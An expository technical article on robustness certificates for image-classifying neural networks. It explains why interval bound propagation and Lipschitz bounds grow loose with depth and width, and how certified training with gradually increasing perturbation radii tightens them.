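# Keeping certified bounds tight in deep networks: training on verification bounds and 1-Lipschitz architectures

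## Robustness certificates and how a loose bound weakens them

A deep neural network can classify a photograph correctly but misclassify a slightly altered copy that looks the same to a person. The copy is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. A robustness certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the network's predicted class. The proof has to come from a bound on how much the network's output can change when the input changes by a limited amount, because there are far too many possible perturbations to test.

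Computers can calculate such bounds quickly, even for large networks. In a deep network, however, the calculated bound is usually far above the true movement, so it can fail to certify an input at which the network is robust. Most work on this problem takes one of two approaches. Certified training minimises a loss that includes the bound itself, which pushes the network towards weights for which the bound is tight. 1-Lipschitz architectures prevent every layer from enlarging the distance between two inputs, which gives a usable bound whatever weights training produces. Both approaches reduce the network's accuracy, and constraining the layers can also restrict the functions it can represent.

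### Perturbations, norms and the margin

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that made a deep network output a chosen wrong class. They found such an adversarial example for every sample they tried, and the changes were hard to see. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial noise with a standard deviation of 0.063 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. With random noise sixteen times as strong, the digits were hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

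A worst-case guarantee needs a limit on the perturbation, which researchers call a threat model. The limit is usually a ball of radius ε around the input, measured in the l-infinity or l2 (Euclidean) norm. In the l-infinity ball, every pixel may change by up to ε simultaneously. In the l2 ball, the sum of the squared changes over all pixels may not exceed ε squared. The usual l-infinity radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One step of an ordinary 8-bit pixel is 1/255.

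Radii in the l-infinity and Euclidean norms are not directly comparable. With d pixels, an l-infinity ball of radius ε contains perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε√d. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, an l-infinity radius of 0.1 therefore allows Euclidean lengths up to 2.8. Converting a certified Euclidean radius to l-infinity divides it by √d. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, certified a median Euclidean radius of 1.02, which they converted to an l-infinity radius of only 0.036.

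The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, the logit, and the prediction is the class with the largest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes:

margin(x) = f_y(x) − max f_i(x), with the maximum over all classes i other than the correct class y.

A positive margin means a correct prediction. The network is robust at a correctly classified input if the margin stays positive everywhere in the ball, which depends on how far the margin can fall from its value at the unperturbed input. A sound bound on this fall is never smaller than the true fall, so it proves robustness if it is smaller than the unperturbed margin. The overestimation is the amount by which the bound exceeds the largest true fall. A proof therefore requires the unperturbed margin to exceed the largest true fall by more than the overestimation.

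### Why exact verification does not scale

Programs would not overestimate the worst case if they could compute it exactly. This is hard for networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, because n units allow up to 2^n combinations of active (z positive) and inactive states. For each combination, the network is a linear function, and computers can find the worst margin efficiently by solving a linear program.

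Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no shortcut is likely. They proved that deciding whether some input in a given region leads to an output in a given region is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof translates the logical problem 3-SAT into a network. In 3-SAT, one has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to hold. Inputs of 0 and 1 stand for false and true, and 1 − x negates x. If the three statements in a clause have values q1, q2 and q3, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), which needs a single ReLU, equals 1 when at least one of them holds and 0 otherwise. The sum of these results over n clauses is n exactly when every clause holds, so a fast program for the network question would also solve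 every 3-SAT problem quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of this proof. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the unit states rather than the continuous input. Certifying a network means showing that no violating input exists, which is the complement of the problem Katz and colleagues posed and is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves coNP-completeness for ReLU networks only four units wide.

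In practice, trained networks are somewhat easier to verify than these worst-case instances, but theory gives little reason to expect this in general. Soltanalian, in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), added independent random noise to every weight, which ought to disrupt a carefully arranged worst case. Exact verification remained hard, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. Brute-force verification enumerates the regions on which a network is linear, and its running time grows like n^((ℓ−1)d) for ℓ layers and input dimension d. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that essentially no algorithm is faster under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about 3-SAT. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is also NP-hard, and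 from three layers upwards so is approximating it within any constant factor.

Complete verifiers exist all the same. Given enough time, they either prove robustness at an input or find a counterexample, typically by splitting on the states of ReLU units and bounding each case. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, observe that hard instances often remain out of reach within a reasonable computing budget. Practical methods therefore give up exactness and keep soundness: a sound but loose bound may fail to prove a true statement, but it never proves a false one. (Randomised smoothing, a different approach, gives guarantees that are only probabilistic.)

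### Two elementary bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses the values of each layer in a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the box by its centre c and its radius r, both vectors with one entry per neuron. At the input, c is the image and every entry of r is ε. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns this into a box with

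centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values come from the worst case. Each neuron j can move up or down by r_j, and the output moves furthest when every neuron moves in whichever direction helps, so the contributions |W_ij| r_j add up. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its rule is to apply it to both ends: limits l = c − r and u = c + r become max(0, l) and max(0, u). At the end, subtracting the highest upper limit among the wrong classes from the lower limit of the correct logit gives a number that the true margin cannot fall below. All this costs about as much as running the network twice.

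For a single linear layer, the interval of each output is exact. The intervals become loose when the next layer combines those outputs as if each could reach its limit independently of the others, and this looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

A Lipschitz bound uses one number to limit how much a whole network can amplify changes to its input. A function f has Lipschitz constant at most L if the distance between f(x) and f(x′) is never more than L times the distance between x and x′. If f has constant L1 and g has constant L2, then applying f after g gives a function with constant at most L1·L2. In the Euclidean norm, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix W, and ReLU has constant 1. The product of the spectral norms is therefore a sound L for the network, but it is loose whenever successive layers do not stretch the same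 directions.

From L and the margin, Tsuzuku and colleagues derived a certificate. No perturbation changes the prediction if its Euclidean length is below

margin / (√2 · L).

The √2 arises because the margin is the difference between two logits. A perturbation of length ε moves the whole vector of logits by at most Lε. The margin shrinks most when this movement splits evenly between the two logits. The correct logit then falls by Lε/√2 and its rival rises by the same amount, so the margin shrinks by √2·Lε. L depends on the network and not on the input, so a program computes it only once. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that each further certificate then takes a single run of the network.

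A small L rules out adversarial examples, but a large L does not imply that they exist, as Szegedy and colleagues pointed out. They computed bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet, an early image network, and found values between 2.75 and 11, whose product is about 790,000. With that product as L, a margin of 10 certifies a radius below 0.00001.

### A robust input without a certificate

A network with two inputs and two classes can show how a loose bound weakens a certificate. Let the logit of class A be ReLU(x1 + x2) and the logit of class B be ReLU(x1). At the input (2, 1), which belongs to class A, the logits are 3 and 2, so the margin is 1. Suppose each input can change by up to 0.5. Both units stay active, so the margin is (x1 + x2) − x1 = x2. The network is robust to these changes because x2 is always at least 0.5.

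IBP starts from the centre (2, 1) and the radius (0.5, 0.5). The rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the new centre is (3, 2) and the new radius is (1, 0.5). Logit A lies between 2 and 4, logit B lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and ReLU changes neither interval. The lower bound on the margin is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so IBP cannot certify the input. These two extreme values cannot occur together, because logit A equals 2 only if x1 is 1.5 and logit B equals 2.5 only if x1 is 2.5. The margin can fall by at most 0.5, but the bound allows a fall of 1.5. The overestimate of 1 is as large as the original margin. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which the true worst-case margin is 0.3 and the IBP bound is −0.6.

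The spectral norm of W is about 1.618, so the Lipschitz certificate does give this input a certified radius of 1/(√2 × 1.618), or about 0.437. The nearest point at which the two classes tie is (2, 0), at a distance of 1, so the certified radius is a little under half the true distance. A cruder calculation might return L = 3.236, twice as much. That bound would still be sound, since L only has to be large enough, but it would halve the certified radius to about 0.218. It would therefore fail to certify perturbations of length 0.3, which the first calculation certifies, even though the network, the input and the prediction are the same.

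In real networks the factor is much larger than two. Tsuzuku and colleagues used ordinary training on a small MNIST network. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful attack used a perturbation of size 0.97, about eighty times as large. Part of that gap arises because attacks don't always find the shortest perturbation, but the computed L was still about forty times the steepest slope they could find anywhere in the network.

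### Robust is not the same as certifiable

Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as independent properties, neither of which implies the other. A network may resist every perturbation in the ball even though there is no workable way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the distance to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but if its margins are small, its certified radii are small too. A certificate also does not show that a prediction is correct, since a network that is confidently wrong at an input can be certified to give the same wrong answer throughout the ball.

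For this reason researchers report both clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share that are both classified correctly and certified at the stated radius. Many papers add accuracy under attack, the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest perturbations an attack could find. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, because attacks can miss perturbations that change the classification. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an "eight" that was still classified correctly after projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, with 200 steps and ten restarts. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a "two".

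Adversarial training trains the network on perturbed inputs found by an attack, usually PGD. Because the attack may miss the worst perturbation, this method minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training, in its original form, minimises an upper bound computed by a verification method such as IBP. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) write these bounds as one inequality: adversarial loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified loss.

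*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained the same architecture both ways, and the results show how much a network's robustness can exceed what can be certified.

| Dataset and l-infinity radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | adversarial (PGD) | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | certified (IBP) | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
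| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial (PGD) | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified (IBP) | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |

The zeros mean that the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, which does not show that the networks lack it. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two. On CIFAR-10, the two networks withstand attacks about equally well, but the one with proofs is thirty points less accurate on clean images. A stronger variant of adversarial training than PGD reached 42.48% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark, again with almost nothing certified.

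Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues checked one IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255 with two methods. Interval bounds alone certified 44.12% of the test images, and a much slower procedure built around an exact solver certified 50.02%. The gap of about six points comes from overestimation by the interval bound, even though the network was trained to make that bound small.

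## Why interval bounds widen with depth and width

IBP becomes looser from layer to layer because a box doesn't record which neuron values occur together. As *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes, the box therefore includes combinations of neuron values that no input produces, even though each value is possible on its own.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, break a network down into four elementary operations: multiplying values by constants, adding them, applying activation functions, and copying a value so that several later neurons can use it. Interval arithmetic is exact for the first three but loses information in copying. If x lies in an interval B, the pair (x, x) lies on the diagonal of the square B × B, but the interval rule returns the whole square. Later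 steps therefore treat the two copies as unrelated variables.

Subtracting one copy of x from the other should give 0, but for x between −1 and 1 interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2]. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives a slightly larger example with the expressions 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, where each variable lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3]. Interval arithmetic bounds the two expressions separately, by [−2, 4] and [−3, 5], and adds the limits to get [−5, 9]. The x and y terms should cancel, but their widths add instead, making the interval seven times too wide. In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so this copying happens throughout the network.

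### The exact radius and the IBP radius

The size of the error is easiest to calculate in a deep linear network, which is a stack of linear layers with no activation functions between them. Let W_1, …, W_L be the weight matrices and let e be the vector of input radii, with one entry per input. The whole network is equivalent to one linear layer with the matrix W_L···W_1. Since the interval rule is exact for one linear layer, the smallest box containing the true outputs has

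exact radius = |W_L···W_1| e.

IBP does not multiply the matrices first. It computes |W_1|e after the first layer, |W_2||W_1|e after the second, and so on, which gives

IBP radius = |W_L|···|W_1| e.

Both boxes are centred on the network's output at the unperturbed input. They differ only in whether the absolute values come after or before the multiplication.

Each entry of W_L···W_1 describes how strongly one input affects one output. It is the sum, over all paths from that input to that output, of the product of the weights along each path. The exact calculation takes the absolute value of this sum, after positive and negative contributions have cancelled. IBP instead adds up the absolute values of the contributions. This total is never smaller than the exact value, so the IBP bound is sound, but it is loose wherever contributions would cancel.

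Mao and colleagues measure the looseness by the tightness ratio, which is the width of the smallest box containing the true outputs divided by the width of the IBP box. For output i of a deep linear network,

τ_i = (|W_L···W_1| e)_i / (|W_L|···|W_1| e)_i.

A ratio of 1 means no overestimation, and a ratio near 0 means the IBP box is far too wide. If all inputs have the same radius ε, ε cancels, so in a linear network the ratio depends only on the weights.

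The two-class network from the previous section, which is linear near the input (2, 1), fits this pattern. Its first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and subtracting the logits to get the margin amounts to a second layer with the single row (1, −1). The product of the two matrices is (0, 1), because x1 reaches the margin by one positive and one negative path, which cancel. Taking absolute values before multiplying gives (2, 1) instead. The entries then add up to 3 rather than 1, so the tightness ratio is one third.

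This example also shows why the last step should compute differences between logits. Mao and colleagues prove that the network is robust on the perturbation ball exactly when every wrong class stays below the correct one in the smallest box around those differences. Any overestimation that affects the certificate therefore comes from the gap between this box and the IBP box.

### Twenty layers that cancel out

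A small example shows how fast the gap can grow with depth. Let H be the 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2. Applied to the inputs x1 and x2, it gives

(x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2.

A second copy of H recovers x1 by adding these two values and dividing by √2, and x2 by subtracting them and dividing by √2. Two copies of H therefore multiply to the identity matrix, as does any even number of copies.

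Suppose both inputs have radius 1. Every entry of |H| is 1/√2, so each output of the first layer has radius 1/√2 + 1/√2 = √2, which is still exact. In the second layer, IBP adds two radii of √2 and divides by √2, which gives 2, although the outputs are x1 and x2 with radius 1. Each further layer multiplies the IBP radius by √2.

| Copies of H | Exact radius | IBP radius | Tightness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
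| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 | 1/32 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 |

After 20 layers, the outputs are identical to the inputs, but the IBP box is 1,024 times too wide. If each input can change by 0.001, the bound allows each output to change by more than 1. (The spectral norm of H is 1, so a Euclidean Lipschitz bound would not grow at all in this network.)

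Width makes the effect stronger. A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix with entries 1 and −1 and perpendicular rows. One exists whenever the dimension d is a power of two. Dividing it by √d makes it orthogonal, so it preserves Euclidean lengths. The absolute values in each row are then 1/√d and add up to √d, so every layer enlarges the IBP radius by a factor of √d. With d = 1,024, this factor is 32. One such layer followed by its inverse therefore produces an overestimation of 1,024, which took 20 layers in two dimensions.

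No orthogonal matrix can enlarge the box by more than a factor of √d, because the absolute values of the entries in a row of Euclidean length 1 add up to at most √d. Krukowski and colleagues show that a random orthogonal matrix comes close to this limit, enlarging the box by a factor of about √(2d/π), or roughly 0.8√d. The product of several orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so the exact box grows by about this factor only once, however many layers there are, while the IBP box grows by it at every layer. Random orthogonal matrices are a natural choice of starting weights for a deep network, so the Hadamard example is not much worse than what a designer would meet in practice.

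### The wrapping effect and the dependency problem

Mathematicians knew about this growth long before anyone applied interval arithmetic to neural networks. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, dates the first observations of it to the early 1960s, when interval methods were new. Researchers wanted guaranteed bounds on the state of a system that changes step by step, such as a numerical solution of a differential equation. They enclosed the possible states in a box, moved the box forward one step, enclosed the result in a new box, and repeated. The enclosures could grow exponentially even when the system was stable.

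The name "wrapping effect" comes from enclosing the result in a new box at each step. The sides of an interval box are parallel to the axes, so the smallest box around a square rotated by 45 degrees has sides √2 times as long as the square's. Rump and Kashiwagi give this as the simplest case in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*. H turns a square into the same tilted shape, and the next layer then starts from the whole box, including its empty corners. In Kühn's example of repeated 45-degree rotations, the overestimation factor after an even number n of steps is (√2)^n. For any linear map T applied n times, the factor is ‖T‖^n / ‖T^n‖, where ‖·‖ measures the greatest enlargement in the l-infinity norm. This factor is large whenever successive steps partly undo one another.

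The "dependency problem" is a broader name for the widening that occurs when a variable appears more than once in a calculation. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, treats wrapping and cancellation as special cases. Wrapping is caused by long chains of nested operations, and in cancellation the widths add although the values subtract. Neumaier's definition of wrapping allows the number of variables to change from step to step, so it covers networks whose layers differ in width. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the term "dependency problem" for neural network verifiers, which reduce it by propagating formulas in terms of the inputs instead of plain numbers.

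### When the interval bound is exact

For a two-layer linear network, Mao and colleagues prove that the IBP box is exact for every input box if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have opposite signs, which means that their contributions cannot cancel.

Non-negative weights automatically satisfy this condition. A layer with such weights has its lowest outputs when its inputs are at their lower limits and its highest outputs when they are at their upper limits. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) builds this property into the architecture by replacing every weight in the linear layers with its absolute value. But networks with only non-negative weights can represent far fewer functions, and Mao and colleagues note that these networks perform considerably worse.

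The condition also allows negative weights but limits how they can be arranged. For any two inputs and any two outputs, if the four corresponding entries of W_2W_1 have a negative product and no weight on the paths from those inputs to those outputs is zero, the IBP bound cannot be exact. H has three positive entries and one negative entry, so no two layers without zero weights can multiply to H and keep an exact bound. If two such layers have a d×d product with no zero entries, an exact bound leaves only 2d − 1 of the product's d² signs free, or 19 of 100 for ten inputs and ten outputs. Further layers make the restriction tighter. Nothing makes a network satisfy it unless training pushes the weights in that direction.

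### Random weights

Before training, weights are random, and their signs are mixed. Mao and colleagues calculate how loose IBP is at this point for a linear network with two layers, whose weights are independent draws from Gaussian distributions with mean zero. Let m be the number of neurons in the hidden layer. The expected exact width divided by the expected IBP width is

τ(m) = √π · Γ((m + 1)/2) / (m · Γ(m/2)),

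where Γ is the Gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractional numbers.

The derivation compares two ways of adding up m paths. For simplicity, let the weights have standard deviation 1. The average absolute value of each weight is then √(2/π), so a path contributes 2/π to the IBP radius on average, and m paths contribute 2m/π. In the exact calculation the contributions have random signs and largely cancel. Their sum behaves like the final position of a random walk of m steps, whose typical distance from the start grows only as √m. For wide layers, its average absolute value is about √(2m/π). Dividing this by 2m/π gives

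τ(m) ≈ √(π / (2m)).

With one hidden neuron there is only one path, so the ratio is 1. It is 0.785 with two neurons, 0.387 with ten, and about 0.125 with a hundred. The penultimate layer of CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network popular in certified training, has 500 neurons. At that width the ratio is about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide after only two layers.

Depth compounds the loss. If a random linear network has L layers and its narrowest hidden layer has m neurons, Mao and colleagues prove that

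τ ≤ τ(m)^⌊L/2⌋,

where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. The proof groups the layers into pairs and applies the two-layer formula to each pair. Because the pairs are independent, their ratios multiply. Six layers of width 500 give a ratio of at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, which means that the IBP box is at least 5,700 times too wide.

This figure understates the problem, because the proof counts only the cancellation within each pair, not between pairs. For random orthogonal layers, the factors that Krukowski and colleagues derive allow a direct estimate. The IBP radius grows by about √(2n/π) at every layer, while the exact radius grows by that factor only once, so IBP overestimates the radius after k layers by a factor of about (√(2n/π))^(k − 1). For six layers of width 500, that factor is about 1.8 million. For two layers, the estimate agrees with the Gaussian formula.

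Mao and colleagues also measured the ratio in untrained CNN7 networks for CIFAR-10, varying their width and depth. The ratio fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts, with and without ReLU units. The prediction held even though convolutional layers reuse the same weights at many positions, which violates the theorem's assumption of independent weights.

### Why smaller weights do not help

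The IBP box grows from layer to layer, so one remedy is to start with smaller weights. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) identifies these "exploded bounds" as an obstacle to certified training and proposes an initialisation that scales the random weights to keep the width of the IBP box roughly constant over depth.

Such scaling narrows the box but leaves the tightness ratio unchanged, because multiplying a weight matrix by a positive number multiplies the exact radius and the IBP radius by that same number. In the example with H, dividing each of the 20 matrices by √2 would keep the IBP radius at 1 throughout. The exact radius would shrink to 1/1,024, so the bound would still be too wide by a factor of 1,024. The difference between the outputs for any two inputs would also shrink by a factor of 1,024.

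Mao and colleagues confirmed this by measuring networks with the rescaled initialisation. As they added layers, the tightness ratio fell exponentially while the loss computed from the IBP bounds hardly changed. The rescaling is still useful because it lets certified training start from bounds of a manageable size and use a shorter schedule. But the overestimation can shrink only if the weights change relative to one another, which training on the bound achieves.

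### What ReLU units change

An inactive ReLU removes every path through it, and an active one leaves its paths unchanged. If no unit changes state inside the perturbation ball, the network is linear there, and the two radius formulas still apply with the weights into inactive units set to zero. Mao and colleagues call the resulting ratio local tightness. It compares how fast the exact box and the IBP box grow as the perturbation radius increases from zero. It can differ between inputs, unlike the ratio for a linear network.

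With random weights, each hidden unit is inactive with probability one half, which removes about half of the paths and halves the IBP radius. The exact radius falls only by a factor of about √2, since a random walk with half as many steps ends about 1/√2 times as far from the start. The ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius in a wide two-layer network therefore rises by a factor of about √2, as if the hidden layer had half as many neurons. At a width of 500, it rises from 0.056 to about 0.079. In simulations on MNIST, Mao and colleagues found that the ratio improved by a factor of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, close to √2 ≈ 1.414.

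IBP loses the relation between input and output at unstable ReLU units, whose input bounds include both negative and positive values. Suppose a unit's input z lies between −1 and 1. The true input-output pairs form a bent line, with output 0 for z ≤ 0 and output z for z > 0. IBP keeps only the intervals [−1, 1] for the input and [0, 1] for the output. As *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains, these two intervals allow every point of a rectangle, including an output of 1 for an input of −1. Later layers may combine this output with other neurons that depend on the same inputs, but IBP has not kept the relation between them.

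The exact box also has no simple formula when some units are unstable, because computing it requires searching through combinations of unit states. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that only the unstable units add combinations, so U of them give up to 2^U. Mixed-integer linear programming handles this search by representing each uncertain state with a binary variable. It gives exact answers, but only for small networks.

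Mao and colleagues used this method to check how well local tightness approximates the true ratio at perturbation radii above zero. They trained a small three-layer convolutional network on MNIST, once with PGD and once with IBP, both at radius 0.05. Up to that radius, the average relative error of local tightness was at most 0.5%, and at radius 0.1 it reached 2.2%. On CIFAR-10, the error stayed below 0.3% for the network trained with PGD. For the one trained with IBP, local tightness was consistently about 1.2% too high.

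These errors are negligible next to ratios that vary by factors of hundreds. The agreement is plausible because only about 1% of units are unstable in the networks and at the radii researchers usually study. The comparison is not feasible for larger networks, so the approximation is less certain there, especially at radii large enough to make many units unstable.

### Narrow layers

Widening a random network lowers its tightness ratio, but Mao and colleagues prove a result suggesting that bottlenecks, layers much narrower than the input, can make networks harder to certify.

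Images have many pixels, but the images in a dataset vary in far fewer independent ways. As a simple model of this, suppose that data with d coordinates all lie in a subspace of dimension k. A linear network with two layers can compress each data point to k numbers and then reconstruct it:

x̂ = U_k U_kᵀ x,

where the columns of U_k are k perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. For points in the subspace, the reconstruction is perfect. A perturbation ball in the l-infinity norm also contains points outside the subspace, however, and the network mixes their coordinates.

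Mao and colleagues let the subspace point in a random direction and put a box of radius ε around a data point. When d is large, the expected IBP radius after reconstruction is about (2/π)·k·ε, which grows in proportion to k. The expected radius of the smallest correct box approaches

(2/√π) · Γ((k + 1)/2) / Γ(k/2) · ε,

which grows only as √k. For k = 100, the IBP radius is about 64ε and the exact radius about 8ε. Dividing the second formula by the first gives exactly τ(k), the ratio for a random two-layer network with k hidden neurons. Experiments with synthetic data showed the same pattern, with linear growth for IBP and slower growth for the smallest box.

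Some perturbation in the box moves an output by the exact radius of 8ε, so that radius is not an overestimate. Each output is a weighted sum of all d inputs. The weights have a typical size of √k/d, so their absolute values add up to roughly √k. A bottleneck therefore makes the outputs more sensitive to perturbations outside the subspace, and it also causes IBP to overestimate that sensitivity.

If the hidden layer is as wide as the input (k = d), the network can use the identity matrix, which reconstructs every point and leaves the box unchanged. Random weights would not give this solution, but training can move towards it. It is impossible when the layer is narrower than the input. Extra width also leaves less looseness for training to remove than extra depth does, because the initial tightness ratio falls as one over the square root of the width but exponentially with the number of layers.

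## How training on interval bounds makes them tighter

The tightness ratio depends on how the weights combine along different paths, which training can change. A loss computed from the interval bound penalises paths that cancel each other, while ordinary training does not. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes IBP as central to all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

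### One training step

For each training image, Gowal and colleagues propagate a box of radius ε through the network, which gives lower and upper limits for each logit. They then build a vector of worst-case logits, using the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class, and compute its cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. With two classes and a margin m, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)), so it falls as the margin grows. No perturbation in the box can give a smaller margin than the worst-case logits do, so the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

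In the two-class network from the first section, with logits ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1), the input (2, 1) has a margin of 1 and a clean loss of 0.31. If each input can change by up to 0.5, the true worst-case margin is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. The IBP bound on the margin is −0.5, so the loss used in IBP training is 0.97.

The bound consists of matrix products, absolute values and maxima, so the program can backpropagate through it as through an ordinary loss. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds when training on the bound, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

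Gowal and colleagues also merge the last linear layer with the logit subtraction, which removes the overestimation from that step. With cross-entropy, merging added about 0.7 percentage points of certified accuracy in a small MNIST network at radius 0.4. Larger networks gained less, apparently because training had already adapted their weights to the bound.

### Raising the perturbation size gradually

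Training on this loss at the full radius from the start fails. An untrained network's output box is so wide that the worst-case logits favour wrong classes on nearly every image. A network that ignores its input has a box of width zero, and if it gives ten classes equal scores, its loss is ln 10, or about 2.3, far below the loss from a very loose bound. Gradient descent can therefore settle on constant outputs. In Gowal and colleagues' MNIST experiments at radius 0.4, networks trained without gradually increasing ε reached at most 11.35% accuracy, the same as predicting "one" for every test image.

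The remedy is to start at ε = 0, where the worst-case logits equal the ordinary ones, and to raise ε slowly. A second schedule shifts the weight between two losses:

loss = κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · certified loss.

κ starts at 1 and falls while ε rises, usually to 0.5 or 0. A final value of 0.5 keeps some pressure on clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps on the clean loss alone, changed ε and κ over the next 50,000, and used the final values for the remaining 45,000. The final ε may exceed the radius used for testing. Their best MNIST network at radius 0.3 came from training at 0.4.

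Later work has often dropped κ as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues brought it back and tuned it automatically, along with the length of the ramp.

### Narrower boxes and tighter boxes

The long ramp made certified training slow: Gowal and colleagues needed 3,200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* traces this partly to the starting weights. In a random ReLU network, a layer with n inputs multiplies the average box width by

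(n/2) · E|w|,

where E|w| is the average absolute weight and the factor 1/2 comes from the ReLU units. Under the common Xavier initialisation this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Gaussian weights with standard deviation √(2π)/n make it exactly 1.

Such rescaling cannot change the tightness ratio, as the previous section explained. With these weights, the box keeps its width, but the ordinary activations shrink at each layer to about √(π/n) of their size, where n is the number of inputs. For 32,768 inputs, that is roughly a hundredfold reduction per layer.

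Batch normalisation restores the scale of the signal. It subtracts the average of each neuron's values over a batch of images, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. IBP training computes these statistics from unperturbed images and applies the same operation to both limits of the box.

Batch normalisation also keeps more ReLU units in use by centring their inputs around zero. IBP training tends to switch off too many units, because this is an easy way to narrow the bounds. A unit whose upper input bound is below zero outputs 0 for every perturbation, so its output interval has zero width. Such a unit contributes nothing to classification, and no gradient passes through it.

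The paper adds two penalties while ε increases toward its target. One applies when the average box width in a layer exceeds the input width by more than a set factor. The other applies when active and inactive units contribute very unequally to a layer's mean and variance. Both fade out as ε approaches the target.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, a seven-layer network without batch normalisation reached 30.57% certified accuracy after 160 passes through the data. Batch normalisation in every layer raised this to 32.99%, and the new initialisation together with both penalties raised it to 34.42%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 42.92% to 48.28%. The initialisation without the penalties slightly lowered certified accuracy. According to Kaulen and colleagues, all state-of-the-art methods now use this regularisation.

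The paper calls its first penalty a "bound tightness" regulariser, but the penalty measures width. As the paper notes, training without batch normalisation can satisfy this penalty trivially by making all outputs small. The certified loss is harder to satisfy this way. In a linear network without biases, multiplying the weights by a constant changes the margin and the IBP radius by the same factor. If the radius exceeds the margin, shrinking the weights brings the worst-case margin closer to zero but never makes it positive. A certificate requires a larger margin relative to the radius, which training can achieve by making the network less sensitive or by removing overestimation.

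### What the loss does to the weights

For a single linear layer, the IBP radius of an output is ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Training on this radius works like l1 regularisation, which penalises absolute weights and drives many of them to zero. In a deep linear network, two paths that cancel contribute nothing to the prediction, but both add to the IBP radius, so training can lower the loss by weakening them.

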